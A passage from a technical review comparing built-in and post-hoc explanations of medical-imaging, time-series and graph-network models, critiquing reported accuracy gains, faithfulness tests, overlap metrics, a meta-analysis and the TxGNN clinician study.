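| Post-hoc concept bottleneck | The same, for the new model only | Whether the concepts are valid for the new images |
| FaCT | How pixels add up to concepts, and concepts to the score | What each concept represents |

Developers can run these tests by treating each concept value as the model's output. For "effusion", they could cover the fluid and check that the value falls, then add a scanner label and check that the value stays the same. They could also measure the value's accuracy at another hospital. A model with 20 findings needs 20 sets of tests, and developers have to repeat them each time they retrain the model.

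## Direct comparisons of the two kinds of model on the same data

Most direct comparisons come from researchers who designed an interpretable model and want to show that it can compete with an ordinary network. Berens made such a comparison for SoftCAM, Arya and colleagues for B-cos networks without the grid pattern, and Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Multi-Label Classification Using Class-Specific Counterfactuals*, for Attri-Net. Each team trained both the interpretable model and an ordinary network, then applied post-hoc methods to the ordinary network.

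### Accuracy

Berens used retinal photographs to detect diabetic eye disease, cross-sectional retinal scans to detect drusen (small deposits under the retina), and chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The other two teams used only chest X-rays. The table gives the AUC of each interpretable model and of ResNet-50, a standard network.

| Interpretable model | Data | ResNet-50 | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|---|
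| SoftCAM | Retinal photographs | 0.923 | 0.926 |
| SoftCAM | Retinal scans | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SoftCAM | RSNA chest X-rays | 0.988 | 0.983 |
| B-cos, grid removed | RSNA chest X-rays | 0.833 | 0.871 |
| B-cos, grid removed | VinBigData chest X-rays | 0.808 | 0.877 |
| Attri-Net | CheXpert chest X-rays | 0.773 | 0.741 |
| Attri-Net | ChestX-ray8 chest X-rays | 0.745 | 0.776 |
| Attri-Net | VinDr-CXR chest X-rays | 0.899 | 0.941 |

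SoftCAM matches ResNet-50 because it only swaps the order of that network's last two steps, so it can compute exactly the same scores. Two of the three tasks were also too easy to show much loss in performance. On the chest X-rays, this is probably because Berens left out images that were abnormal for reasons other than pneumonia.

The advantage of B-cos networks depended on how Arya and colleagues trained them. They tried six training recipes on the RSNA images, with three random seeds and five divisions of the data for each. The averages below are for three of the recipes, using B-cos networks that still had the grid pattern. Recall is the share of pneumonia cases that a network finds.

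| Training images | AUC, ResNet-50 | AUC, B-cos | Recall, ResNet-50 | Recall, B-cos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.837 | 0.835 | 56% | 54% |
| Heavily altered at random | 0.835 | 0.877 | 56% | 56% |
| Heavily altered, pneumonia shown more often | 0.833 | 0.867 | 51% | 75% |

Arya and colleagues present the higher recall as a benefit of B-cos networks, but with heavily altered images it appeared only when the team also showed pneumonia images more often during training. Under that combination, the B-cos network's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 80.5%. The ordinary network's AUC stayed between 0.830 and 0.837 under all six training recipes. B-cos networks may learn more from altered images, or the other training settings may have suited the ordinary network badly. Both networks trained with the same loss function, the measure of error that training minimises. In a separate test on everyday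 photographs, the team used this loss function only for the B-cos networks and a more common one for the ordinary networks.

Removing the grid pattern also reduced the B-cos network's performance. On VinBigData, where the task was to detect 14 findings, blurring the feature maps before shrinking them lowered the network's AUC from 0.919 to 0.877. Its mean average precision, which depends more on how many of the flagged cases are correct, fell from 53.5% to 47.8%. The ordinary network had a lower AUC than the blurred B-cos network but a higher mean average precision, at 50.6%.

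Attri-Net's gain on ChestX-ray8 is similarly uncertain. It scored about 0.03 higher than the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues trained, but they also list a published result of 0.790 for another network, ChestNet, higher than Attri-Net's 0.776. An interpretable model can therefore appear to improve or reduce accuracy, depending on the model it is compared with.

For mammograms, *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) compared three prototype networks with three black boxes. The black boxes performed better overall, though the prototype networks were competitive. The best prototype network, BRAIxProtoPNet++, reached an AUC of 0.86 on the public CMMD dataset. The researchers had to reimplement this network, and their version's AUC was 0.02 lower than the published one. For ProtoPNet, the gap was 0.01. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between an interpretable model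 and a black box may therefore reflect who trained them.

### The reported penalty of 5–7%

A meta-analysis by Singh, Hathaway and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Post hoc Explanations*, gives a much less favourable estimate. It reviewed 67 studies of radiology, pathology and ophthalmology, of which 31 provided enough data to compare accuracy. On average, the interpretable models' AUC was lower by 0.063 in radiology, 0.058 in pathology and 0.071 in ophthalmology. Singh and colleagues suggest that this gap may be a fundamental limit of the architecture.

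The average can't be a limit for every interpretable design, because SoftCAM can compute the same scores as an ordinary ResNet-50. It also depends on which designs the 31 studies used, and Singh and colleagues do not break it down by design. Their examples of interpretable models are logistic regression, decision trees and additive models. These would probably do much worse than a deep network when working directly from pixels, but we could infer little from that about prototype networks or evidence maps.

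Singh and colleagues reconstructed each curve from the reported sensitivity (the share of sick patients a model identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), which adds uncertainty to the AUCs because a single pair of these values fixes only one point on the curve. If both values are 0.80, connecting that point to the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an AUC of 0.80. Assuming instead that the scores of sick and healthy patients follow two equally wide bell curves gives 0.88. The 0.08 difference is larger than the reported penalty. Using the same assumption for both models would cancel some, but not necessarily all, of the error.

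The individual comparisons have the opposite weakness, since their authors wanted the interpretable model to do well. Together, the results are consistent with a loss in performance that depends on how much the design restricts the network. The loss can be zero when only the last step changes, and may reach several hundredths of AUC when a model has to classify from a few simple features.

### Overlap with doctors' markings

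Berens also compared SoftCAM's evidence maps with post-hoc heat maps of the ordinary networks. Clinicians had marked the lesions in 65 of the retinal photographs and 40 of the scans, and the chest X-rays came with boxes around the signs of pneumonia. To measure precision, Berens divided each image into patches of 33 × 33 pixels, took the 15 patches with the highest values on a map and counted how many touched a marked area. The table gives the precision for ResNet-50, along with the result of a deletion test that removed 15 patches. Higher precision and lower deletion scores are better.

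| Explanation | Photographs: precision | Photographs: deletion | Scans: precision | Scans: deletion | X-rays: precision | X-rays: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| SoftCAM | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
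| SoftCAM, sparse | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.95 |

Plain SoftCAM and Grad-CAM have nearly the same precision on the photographs and X-rays. This is expected, because on ResNet-50 the two maps differ only by constants until Grad-CAM removes the negative values. The large gap on the retinal scans must therefore come from removing those negative values, from other processing of the maps or from differences between the two trained networks, and not from one map being built in and the other post-hoc.

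The clearest improvement comes from a sparsity penalty, which pushes weak evidence towards zero during training. It nearly doubled SoftCAM's precision on the scans, and the AUC never fell by more than 0.004. But sparse maps miss more of a large lesion. On the X-rays, the share of the map's positive evidence that fell inside the boxes rose from 53% to 65%, while a score for how fully the map covered the boxes fell from 0.25 to 0.18. A different penalty, which discourages large values more than small ones, had the opposite effect, lowering the share to 44% and raising the coverage score to 0.32. Developers can thus choose between precise and complete maps during training, which they can't do with a post-hoc map of a finished network.

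Arya and colleagues measured overlap differently. They rescaled each map to a maximum of 1, kept the pixels above 0.5 and divided the area these pixels shared with the radiologists' boxes by the total area covered by the pixels, the boxes or both. They also measured the share of positive attribution inside the boxes. The table compares Grad-CAM on an ordinary network with the built-in map of a B-cos network that blurs its feature maps to avoid the grid.

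| Data and network | Overlap, Grad-CAM | Overlap, built-in | Share inside, Grad-CAM | Share inside, built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSNA, ResNet-50 | 4.4% | 10.6% | 16.3% | 20.1% |
| RSNA, ConvNeXt-base | 18.7% | 2.1% | 15.3% | 20.1% |
| VinBigData, ResNet-50 | 9.2% | 5.4% | 9.4% | 9.0% |
| VinBigData, ConvNeXt-tiny | 17.3% | 4.6% | 14.9% | 14.6% |
| VinBigData, ConvNeXt-base | 15.6% | 4.6% | 14.1% | 16.2% |
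| VinBigData, DenseNet-121 | 9.1% | 4.3% | 5.3% | 7.1% |

Arya and colleagues write that the B-cos explanations are much better localised than Grad-CAM. Their overlap figures support this for only one of the six combinations, though the share inside the boxes is higher for the B-cos explanations in four.

The two measures disagree because large, smooth areas score higher on overlap. Suppose a box covers 10,000 pixels. If a detailed map has 200 pixels above the threshold, all inside the box, its overlap is 200/10,000, or 2%. A blurry patch of 20,000 pixels that covers 8,000 pixels of the box has an overlap of 8,000/22,000, or 36%, although most of the patch lies outside the box. B-cos networks assign a contribution to every pixel, so one very bright pixel can push nearly all the others below the threshold. Removing the grid raised the overlap for every combination of dataset and network, but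 on RSNA with ResNet-50 it lowered the share inside the boxes from 24.1% to 20.1%.

A map that overlaps better with the boxes isn't necessarily more faithful to the model. Arya and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the B-cos networks, so that Grad-CAM and the built-in map explained the same network. For one of the grid-free networks on RSNA, Grad-CAM had an overlap of 22.9% and the built-in map had 9.6%, even though the built-in contributions add up exactly to that network's score and Grad-CAM's values generally do not.

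### Scores that depend on the network

The deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness, and its results for SoftCAM are mixed. Sparse SoftCAM did far better than every post-hoc method on the retinal scans with ResNet-50. On the photographs, it had the highest precision but one of the worst deletion scores, while Guided Backprop had the best deletion score. On the X-rays, all the scores were between 0.95 and 0.98, so removing 15 patches, about 6% of the image, hardly affected any of the networks.

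These scores also compare different networks, because Berens explained the ordinary network with post-hoc methods and SoftCAM with its own maps. Suppose removing the top patches halves the evidence in both networks. In the first, z falls from 8 to 4 and confidence from 0.9997 to 0.982, a 2% drop. In the second, z falls from 2 to 1 and confidence from 0.88 to 0.73, a 17% drop. The second explanation would seem much more faithful, although both identified half the evidence. The sparsity penalty may improve the deletion score partly in this way. Measuring the change in z as a share of its original value would avoid the problem in this example.

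When Berens extended the test to several diagnoses at once, sparse SoftCAM had the best deletion score in three of four combinations of data and network. The exception was VGG-16 on the retinal photographs, where LayerCAM scored 0.869 and sparse SoftCAM 0.882 (lower is better).

Sun and colleagues used a different measure, class sensitivity, to test whether an explanation for a disease highlights more in patients who have it. They arranged the attribution maps of four X-rays in a square, with the disease present in only one, and divided the total attribution in that map by the total in all four. A perfect score is 1, and four equally strong maps would score 0.25.

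| Explanation | CheXpert | ChestX-ray8 | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| SHAP | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| Gifsplanation | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| CoDA-Net (built-in) | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Attri-Net (built-in) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Attri-Net scored highest on all three datasets, but its lead over SHAP on CheXpert was only 0.01. CoDA-Net, a predecessor of B-cos networks, scored lower than SHAP on CheXpert and about the same on ChestX-ray8, so the built-in explanations were not consistently better than post-hoc ones.

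Attri-Net's training also rewards what the test measures. A penalty shrinks the values in its maps, and it counts twice as much for X-rays without the disease as for those with it. If a map totals 10 for the sick patient and 5 for each of the three healthy ones, the score is 10/25, or 0.40. Halving the values for the healthy patients raises it to 10/17.5, or 0.57. The ordinary network had no such penalty, and a faithful map of it may have to show a lot of attribution for a healthy patient, for example when strong evidence for and against a disease cancels out. Still, Grad-CAM's scores below 0.25 mean that its maps were on average brighter for patients without the disease, which is a reason not to take a bright map as a sign of disease.

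### Marked evidence in time series

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorMoE*, carried out a similar comparison for time series with their own interpretable model. AnchorMoE cuts a recording into short patches and sends each one to a few small networks, called experts. Each patch contributes to the score for every class, and the contributions add up exactly to that score. The contributions are not independent, because the weight of a patch depends on the reliability the model assigns to all the others, and the experts also receive information about how the patch compares with the average patch.

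On 18 standard datasets, AnchorMoE had the best average accuracy rank of ten classifiers, at 1.42, and the runner-up had 4.39. Xie and colleagues highlight the Cricket dataset, where AnchorMoE's accuracy was 0.995 and FEDformer's was 0.449, but FEDformer was the weakest of the ten there and MiniRocket reached 0.986. Xie and colleagues chose AnchorMoE's settings separately for each dataset and do not describe a similar search for the other classifiers.

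To test the explanations, Xie and colleagues generated four datasets of recordings with 128 time steps and four channels. One or two short shapes in each recording identified the class. Two of the datasets also contained distractors, conspicuous shapes unrelated to the class. The other two had a faint shift across the whole last channel that depended on the class. Only the short shapes were marked as correct. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve for AnchorMoE and four other rankings, including FIT, a post-hoc method that alters parts of the recording.

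| Dataset | Random | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | FIT | AnchorMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shape and a shift | 0.199 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.353 | 0.584 |
| Two shapes and a shift | 0.389 | 0.317 | 0.458 | 0.510 | 0.643 |
| Two shapes, one distractor | 0.392 | 0.512 | 0.734 | 0.578 | 0.799 |
| Two shapes, three distractors | 0.396 | 0.492 | 0.657 | 0.589 | 0.746 |

AnchorMoE's lead over the best post-hoc method was largest in the two datasets with a shift, at 0.23 and 0.13, but the right answer is also least certain there because a network could identify the class from the shift. A faithful attribution would then highlight unmarked time steps and score badly, which may be why the plain gradient did worse than random on these datasets. The datasets with distractors provide better evidence for AnchorMoE, because only the marked shapes carry information about the class. Its lead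 over integrated gradients in those datasets was 0.07 and 0.09. However, Xie and colleagues do not specify which network the post-hoc methods explained.

They also ran two removal tests on seven real datasets. In one, they kept only the 20% of time steps that each method ranked highest and retrained a classifier on them. AnchorMoE was clearly best on only two datasets, and on the Heartbeat recordings its accuracy was 0.729, compared with 0.777 for FIT. In the other, they measured how much more accuracy fell when they removed the most important steps first than when they removed the least important first. AnchorMoE had the largest difference on all seven datasets.

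### Pooled fidelity scores

Singh and colleagues' meta-analysis also ranks post-hoc methods by fidelity, which they define as the correlation between an explanation's importance scores and how much masking parts of the image changes the prediction. The pooled fidelity scores are 0.81 for LIME, 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.38 for SHAP.

These numbers are not directly comparable, because LIME fits its linear model to the same kind of masked image that the test uses, so it almost directly optimises the quantity being measured. Shapley values measure something different. Suppose a network's score is 0.1, plus 0.6 if it detects a cloudy lung, a scanner label or both, plus 0.2 if it detects an enlarged heart, and an X-ray contains all three. The exact Shapley values are 0.3 for the lung, 0.3 for the label and 0.2 for the heart. Masking the features one at a time lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.2. The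 correlation between the two lists is −1, the worst possible fidelity, although the Shapley values are correct by their own definition.

Correlations also depend on the size of the masked regions and on what replaces them, and the pooled studies did not follow a common procedure. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and report that more than 75% of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. An average over such different experiments does not estimate a fixed property of LIME or SHAP. The same applies to their stability results. The correlation between SHAP's rankings before and after adding 10% noise was 0.89 in radiology but 0.42 in ophthalmology. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of image, but the networks and the versions of SHAP may have differed too.

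The article also contradicts itself by giving LIME a fidelity of 0.81 and later putting LIME and SHAP together at 30–40%. It concludes that post-hoc explanations misrepresent the model in 55–68% of cases, but a correlation can't show how often that happens. Its reference list has 38 entries, too few to identify all 67 studies. The ranking is therefore a poor reason to prefer LIME to SHAP.

### What a fair comparison would need

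Equal tuning means giving both models the same number of attempts to find good settings, not identical settings. This matters because changing only the training images in Arya and colleagues' study turned a tie into a 0.04 lead for the B-cos network. The task should also be hard enough for a difference between the models to show, and the test should include images from a hospital that supplied no training data.

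Independent researchers would have less reason to tune one kind of model more carefully than the other. Alternatively, supporters of each approach could train their own models and have a third team test them on images neither side had seen. An accurate interpretable model should also have to pass tests of its explanation, because a concept bottleneck can match a black box's accuracy by passing on information that its concept labels do not describe.

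Researchers should compare both kinds of explanation on the same network where possible, as Arya and colleagues did with Grad-CAM and the B-cos maps. If the networks must differ, a planted signal is a better basis for comparison than a doctor's markings, provided the researchers first check how much each network relies on it. In the one such experiment with confounders in chest X-rays, SHAP and Attri-Net were the two best methods.

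Finding a measure that favours neither side is harder. Masking tests suit methods that work by masking, overlap tests suit coarse maps, and tests of exact addition suit models designed to add up. Researchers could start from a question a doctor would ask, such as whether the score would fall if the scanner label were missing, and check the answer they get from each explanation against the network's actual output. They should also avoid scoring a model on something its training directly rewarded. For example, the 2024 version of Attri-Net has an option that trains the maps to stay inside areas doctors have marked. Sun and colleagues introduced it to stop the model from learning shortcuts, but it would also give Attri-Net an advantage over an ordinary network in any test of overlap with such areas.

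## Explanations that use knowledge graphs

Heat maps and lists of findings identify parts of the input but do not show how those parts are related. A knowledge graph stores relations as facts, such as "insulin treats diabetes", that each link two named things. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions* that many of these graphs are incomplete, so researchers train models to predict the missing facts.

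Suppose a small graph contains four facts about the drug sildenafil and pulmonary hypertension, which is high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs:

- Sildenafil inhibits the enzyme PDE5.
- PDE5 contributes to pulmonary hypertension.
- Sildenafil resembles the drug tadalafil.
- Tadalafil treats pulmonary hypertension.

A model predicts with a probability of 0.88 that sildenafil also treats pulmonary hypertension. Two paths in the graph support this, one through PDE5 and one through tadalafil.

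### Three ways to use the graph

A model can make its prediction by following links in the knowledge graph. A simple model of this kind gives each path a strength and adds the strengths. If the tadalafil path has a strength of 1.5 and the PDE5 path 0.5, the total z is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. The two paths are a built-in explanation, and their contributions are exact.

A graph neural network also computes its prediction from the links. Each node starts with a list of numbers. In every layer, it combines its own list with those of its neighbours, so after two layers sildenafil's list depends on everything within two links. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) describes TxGNN, a model for finding new uses of existing drugs. TxGNN multiplies the final lists for the drug and the disease by a list for the relation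 "treats", entry by entry, and adds up the products. With lists of (1, 2), (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the total is again 2. These numbers don't show which links mattered, so a post-hoc method has to score the links.

A program can also look up facts after the prediction and attach them to it. Suppose a model that never sees the graph has learned that drugs with names ending in "-afil" treat pulmonary hypertension. The program searches the graph, finds the PDE5 path and prints it next to the prediction. The path is medically correct, but it contains no information about the model. Deleting the PDE5 facts from the graph would remove the explanation and leave the prediction at 0.88.

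Such a search can also find true facts that support a wrong prediction. TxGNN's graph has 123,527 nodes and 8,063,026 links, about 65 links per node, so short paths probably connect many drugs to diseases they do not treat.

### Learning which links to keep

GNNExplainer, which Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) introduced in *GNNExplainer*, looks for a small part of the graph that is enough to reproduce a network's prediction. It gives each link a mask value between 0 and 1, multiplies the link by that value and adjusts the values by gradient descent. In simplified form, it minimises

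−ln P(prediction | masked graph) + λ · (sum of the mask values)

The first term is small if the masked graph still gives the prediction a high probability. The second term penalises large explanations, and a further penalty pushes the mask values towards 0 or 1. The program then discards links with low mask values. It can also learn a similar mask for node features.

Suppose a graph network behaves like the simple model above, and λ is 0.1.

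| Links kept | Probability | −ln P | Size penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Tadalafil path | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| PDE5 path | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.67 |

The tadalafil path has the lowest total, so the explanation leaves out PDE5, even though the network used it. With λ = 0.02, keeping all four links would give the lowest total. A link may therefore be missing only because the researcher set a high penalty.

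Some compromise of this kind is unavoidable for many graph networks. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation strictly faithful if changes outside it never affect the output and changes inside it always do. The paper proves that if an ordinary network never gives two different neighbourhoods the same numbers, the only strictly faithful explanation is the entire part of the graph that feeds into the prediction. That part is the same whatever weights the network has learned, so it is useless as an explanation.

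The search can also return different explanations on different runs. If the PDE5 path and the tadalafil path each gave a probability of 0.82, one run might return the first and another the second. Each explanation would be sufficient, but the two would share no links. *GNNX-BENCH* (2023) reports that explainers started from different random seeds give dissimilar explanations of the same network. *Measuring What Matters* therefore measures stability by running an explainer repeatedly on the same input and comparing the scores, which shows users whether they need to run it more than once.

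### Removing facts and retraining

Many models that predict missing facts learn a list of numbers for each thing and each relation. Unlike graph neural networks, they use the graph only during training. Deleting a fact after training would not change their predictions, so the researcher has to delete it from the training data to test its effect.

Kelpie, a method that Rossi, Firmani and colleagues (2022) present in *Explaining Link Prediction Systems based on Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, looks for the combination of training facts that made a prediction possible. Lonardi and colleagues define the effect of removing a set of facts as

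effect = rank after retraining − original rank

Suppose pulmonary hypertension ranks first among the diseases that sildenafil might treat, and removing one fact moves it to 16th place (an effect of 15), while removing two facts moves it to 31st (an effect of 30). Lonardi and colleagues argue that neither explanation is better, because one is shorter and the other more effective. They criticise studies that compare only effectiveness.

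Fully retraining the model for every candidate takes too long, so most programs approximate retraining and restrict the search. Kelpie returns at most four facts, all involving the subject of the prediction. In the example, it could return "sildenafil resembles tadalafil" but never "tadalafil treats pulmonary hypertension", even if the second fact mattered more. Retraining also has the same weakness as in ROAR, because a model retrained without the tadalafil facts may rely on PDE5 instead and keep the same ranking.

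*Hakken* (2026) predicts future scientific discoveries. It measures how well a few facts support a prediction by giving them to a surrogate model that stands in for the original, so the measurement is only as faithful to the original model as the surrogate is.

### A benchmark with planted shapes

*Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* (Agarwal, Queen and colleagues, 2022) introduces GraphXAI, a benchmark that includes artificial graphs for which the correct explanations are known. One has more than 10,000 nodes and many planted groups of nodes in the shape of a house. A node's class depends on how many houses are in its immediate neighbourhood, so a correct explanation should highlight the houses.

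The table gives three scores for explanations that highlight nodes. Overlap compares the highlighted nodes with the planted houses. Unfaithfulness measures how much the network's output changes when only the highlighted part keeps its original values. Instability is the largest change in the explanation after tiny changes to the graph that leave the network's behaviour almost the same.

| Method | Overlap (higher is better) | Unfaithfulness (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
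|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.148 | 0.579 | 0.920 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.534 | 0.431 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.142 | 0.545 | 0.727 |
| Plain gradient | 0.193 | 0.392 | 0.806 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.222 | 0.452 | 0.263 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.557 | 0.217 |
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.254 | 0.745 |

SubgraphX, which searches for connected groups of nodes and scores them with Shapley values, was the best at finding the houses and the most faithful, but one of the least stable. PGExplainer, which trains a second network to predict the masks, was the most stable but hardly more faithful than random scores. GNNExplainer found the houses less often than random scores did, although it had beaten the alternatives by up to 43% in Ying and colleagues' own tests with planted shapes.

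As with other planted signals, an explanation with low overlap may still be faithful, since a network might recognise a house from its roof alone. SubgraphX's lead is more convincing because it also had the best faithfulness score, which doesn't depend on where the houses are.

Average unfaithfulness also depended on the shape, and was about 60% lower when Agarwal and colleagues planted triangles instead of houses. This suggests that explanations could be less faithful in medicine, where the reason for a prediction may involve many connected facts.

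A newer benchmark, *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), uses 50,000 molecules and seven tasks with known answers. It first checks whether a method can identify molecules with no relevant atoms, then measures how well the method finds relevant atoms. The first check tests for false alarms, which measuring overlap with a planted shape cannot detect.

### Networks that select their own evidence

Self-explaining graph networks have a selector that picks out a small part of the graph and a classifier that is meant to make the prediction from that part alone. The selected links are therefore supposed to be a faithful explanation by design.

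*How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) found it hard to defend the claim that these networks give faithful explanations. Faithfulness varied greatly between datasets, and comparison with an uninformed baseline made the problem even clearer. For networks that use prototypes, the paper suggests that an explanation can be faithful to the prototypes but lose its guarantee of faithfulness when a program translates it back into nodes and links. ProtoPNet has the same problem when it draws a box on an image.

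Information can reach the classifier without appearing in the selection. A link with a score of 0.1 may still pass on a tenth of its signal, and the node values passed to the classifier may already contain information from unselected neighbours. In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues scored faithfulness from 0 to 100 by combining whether the selected part is sufficient for the prediction with whether it is necessary. On the BBBP set of molecules, three self-explaining networks were 79% to 84% accurate but scored only 23 to 33 for faithfulness.

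Forcing the scores of unselected links to exactly zero raised one network's faithfulness on BBBP from 33 to 46 and its accuracy from 82% to 84%. The same change lowered another network's accuracy on artificial graphs from 92% to 53%, probably because gradient-based training works poorly with exact zeros.

An explanation can be meaningless even when the classifier receives only the selected part of the graph. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows this with graphs of red and blue nodes that also contain exactly one green and one violet node. The task is to decide whether there are more blue nodes than red. The selector counts the colours, then passes on the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise, so the classifier only has to check which node it received. Every answer is correct, but no explanation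 includes a red or blue node.

The same could happen with drugs and diseases. Every graph for a drug–disease pair contains a drug and a disease, so a selector could highlight the drug for "treats" and the disease for "does not treat". The real reasoning would then happen inside the selector, as it can in Attri-Net's generator.

A simple removal test can miss this. If a researcher removes everything except the green node, no red or blue nodes remain, so blue does not win, the prediction stays "green" and the explanation appears sufficient. Azzolin and colleagues propose a stricter test that keeps the explanation, restores different parts of the rest of the graph and rejects the explanation if any version changes the prediction. Restoring only the blue nodes would change the prediction, so this test would reject the green node as an explanation.

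They applied this test to networks that they had trained normally, with settings that encouraged small explanations.

| Data | Network | Accuracy | Explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% |
| Handwritten digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| Handwritten digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% |
| Molecules that may cause mutations | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% |
| Molecules that may cause mutations | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% |
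| Sentences, positive or negative | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% |

The test can reject a faithful explanation if a partly restored graph is unlike anything in the training data, so the high rates may be overestimates. But the explanations themselves support the result, since SMGNN highlighted green and violet nodes in the coloured graphs and background pixels in the digit images. A low rate can also be misleading. GSAT's rejection rate on the sentences was zero because it selected the whole graph every time.

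The failure is also easy to produce on purpose. Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT to highlight atoms of their choice in the molecules that may cause mutations, and its accuracy fell only from 80.6% to 79.6%. A standard test that removes the explanation rejected 5% of these explanations, which were known to be unfaithful, while the stricter test rejected 94%.

Self-explaining networks can be unstable in a way that post-hoc methods are not. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran networks on the links the networks had selected, and the second selection often differed from the first. On artificial graphs where the relevant links were known, the scores of those links changed little, and most of the changes were in the scores of irrelevant links. Tai and colleagues infer that these scores depend mainly on the surrounding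 links, which are weaker in the second run.

The remedy lowers each link's score in proportion to how much it changed between runs. For example, if one link falls from 0.8 to 0.3 in the second run and another stays at 0.7, a correction of strength 1 lowers the first link's original score to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The second link stays at 0.7 and now ranks higher. The correction made explanations agree better with the known answers and required about 4–6% more computation. However, the classifier made its original prediction with the uncorrected scores, so the corrected explanation is partly post-hoc. It describes the prediction exactly only if the classifier runs again with the new scores.

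### Scans and patient records

A knowledge graph for chest X-rays might contain facts such as "heart failure can cause effusion". A concept bottleneck has named findings such as effusion, but no links between them. If the model uses these links to make its prediction, a doctor can follow the prediction from one finding to the next. But any leakage into the value labelled "effusion" would pass along the link to "heart failure", and the link would still look medically correct.

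*BrainNNExplainer* (2021) learns a single mask over the connections in brain graphs, shared by everyone in a dataset, then trains the disease model further on the masked graphs. The mask begins as a post-hoc explanation and becomes part of the model. Because it is the same for every patient, it may reveal connections that matter for the disease in general, but it cannot explain why the model gave two patients different diagnoses.

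Suppose a graph links a patient to each drug and test result in their medical record, with dates. Deleting the link to an antibiotic creates the record of a patient who did not receive it, just as a dose of zero would in a time series, rather than hiding whether the patient received it.

### What the TxGNN study measured

TxGNN comes with both a faithfulness test and a human evaluation. Its explanations use GraphMask. After training, GraphMask learns which links the network does not need and gives each link a score from 0 to 1. The display shows paths of high-scoring links between the drug and the disease. Huang and colleagues call the approach self-explaining, but it is post-hoc in the sense used here.

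To test GraphMask's scores, the researchers kept only the links that scored above 0.5, an average of 14.9% of the graph. The area under the precision-recall curve barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.886. With only the other 85.1% of links, it fell to 0.628. GraphMask's scores also changed less than those of GNNExplainer, integrated gradients and a third method when the researchers randomly altered the graph.

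This is good evidence that the high-scoring links as a group contain what the network needs, but weaker evidence for the paths that a doctor sees. If the average applies to the full graph, 14.9% is about 1.2 million links, while a displayed path has only a few. The precision-recall curve also summarises many predictions, so it could stay the same even if some of them changed. A more direct test would remove the displayed path and check whether the score for that drug and disease falls.

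Huang and colleagues also compared the paths for three rare diseases with medical evidence. For Kleefstra syndrome, a genetic condition that delays speech, TxGNN ranked the sedative zolpidem first, with a path through a gene that the drug acts on. Reports that zolpidem can temporarily improve alertness and speech in some people with brain injuries make the prediction and the path more plausible, but they do not show that the network relied on that path. *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* also presents paths through a graph as explanations. It searches the literature for the predicted drug–disease pairs, which checks the predictions but not whether the paths are faithful.

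In the human evaluation, five clinicians, five clinical researchers and two pharmacists each judged 16 predictions, of which 12 were correct. With explanations, their accuracy rose by 46% and their confidence by 49%, and they took longer to decide. Eleven of the 12 participants agreed that the predictions and explanations were valuable.

The study measured usefulness, not faithfulness. Participants judged whether a drug was likely to work, and a true path that a program had looked up without using the network might have helped them just as much. The gain in accuracy is also hard to interpret, because someone who accepted every prediction would have been right 75% of the time. Eight of the 12 participants said they would not rely on the predictions without explanations, so the paths could have improved accuracy simply by making people more willing to agree. Including as many wrong predictions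 as correct ones would have shown whether the paths also helped participants reject the wrong ones.

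## Studies of clinicians and explanations

The TxGNN evaluation tested whether explanations helped people judge predictions, and medical imaging has many similar studies. Some compare heat maps with the areas that radiologists mark on the same images. Others give clinicians predictions with and without explanations and count how often the clinicians reach the right diagnosis.

### Radiologists' markings as a standard

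CheXlocalize is a set of chest X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection on which radiologists outlined ten findings. The study that introduced it tested seven attribution methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines on the test images, and three others separately outlined the same findings for comparison with the maps. The study measured overlap with the reference outline and hit rate, which is the share of findings for which the brightest point of the map, or the single point a radiologist chose, fell inside that outline.

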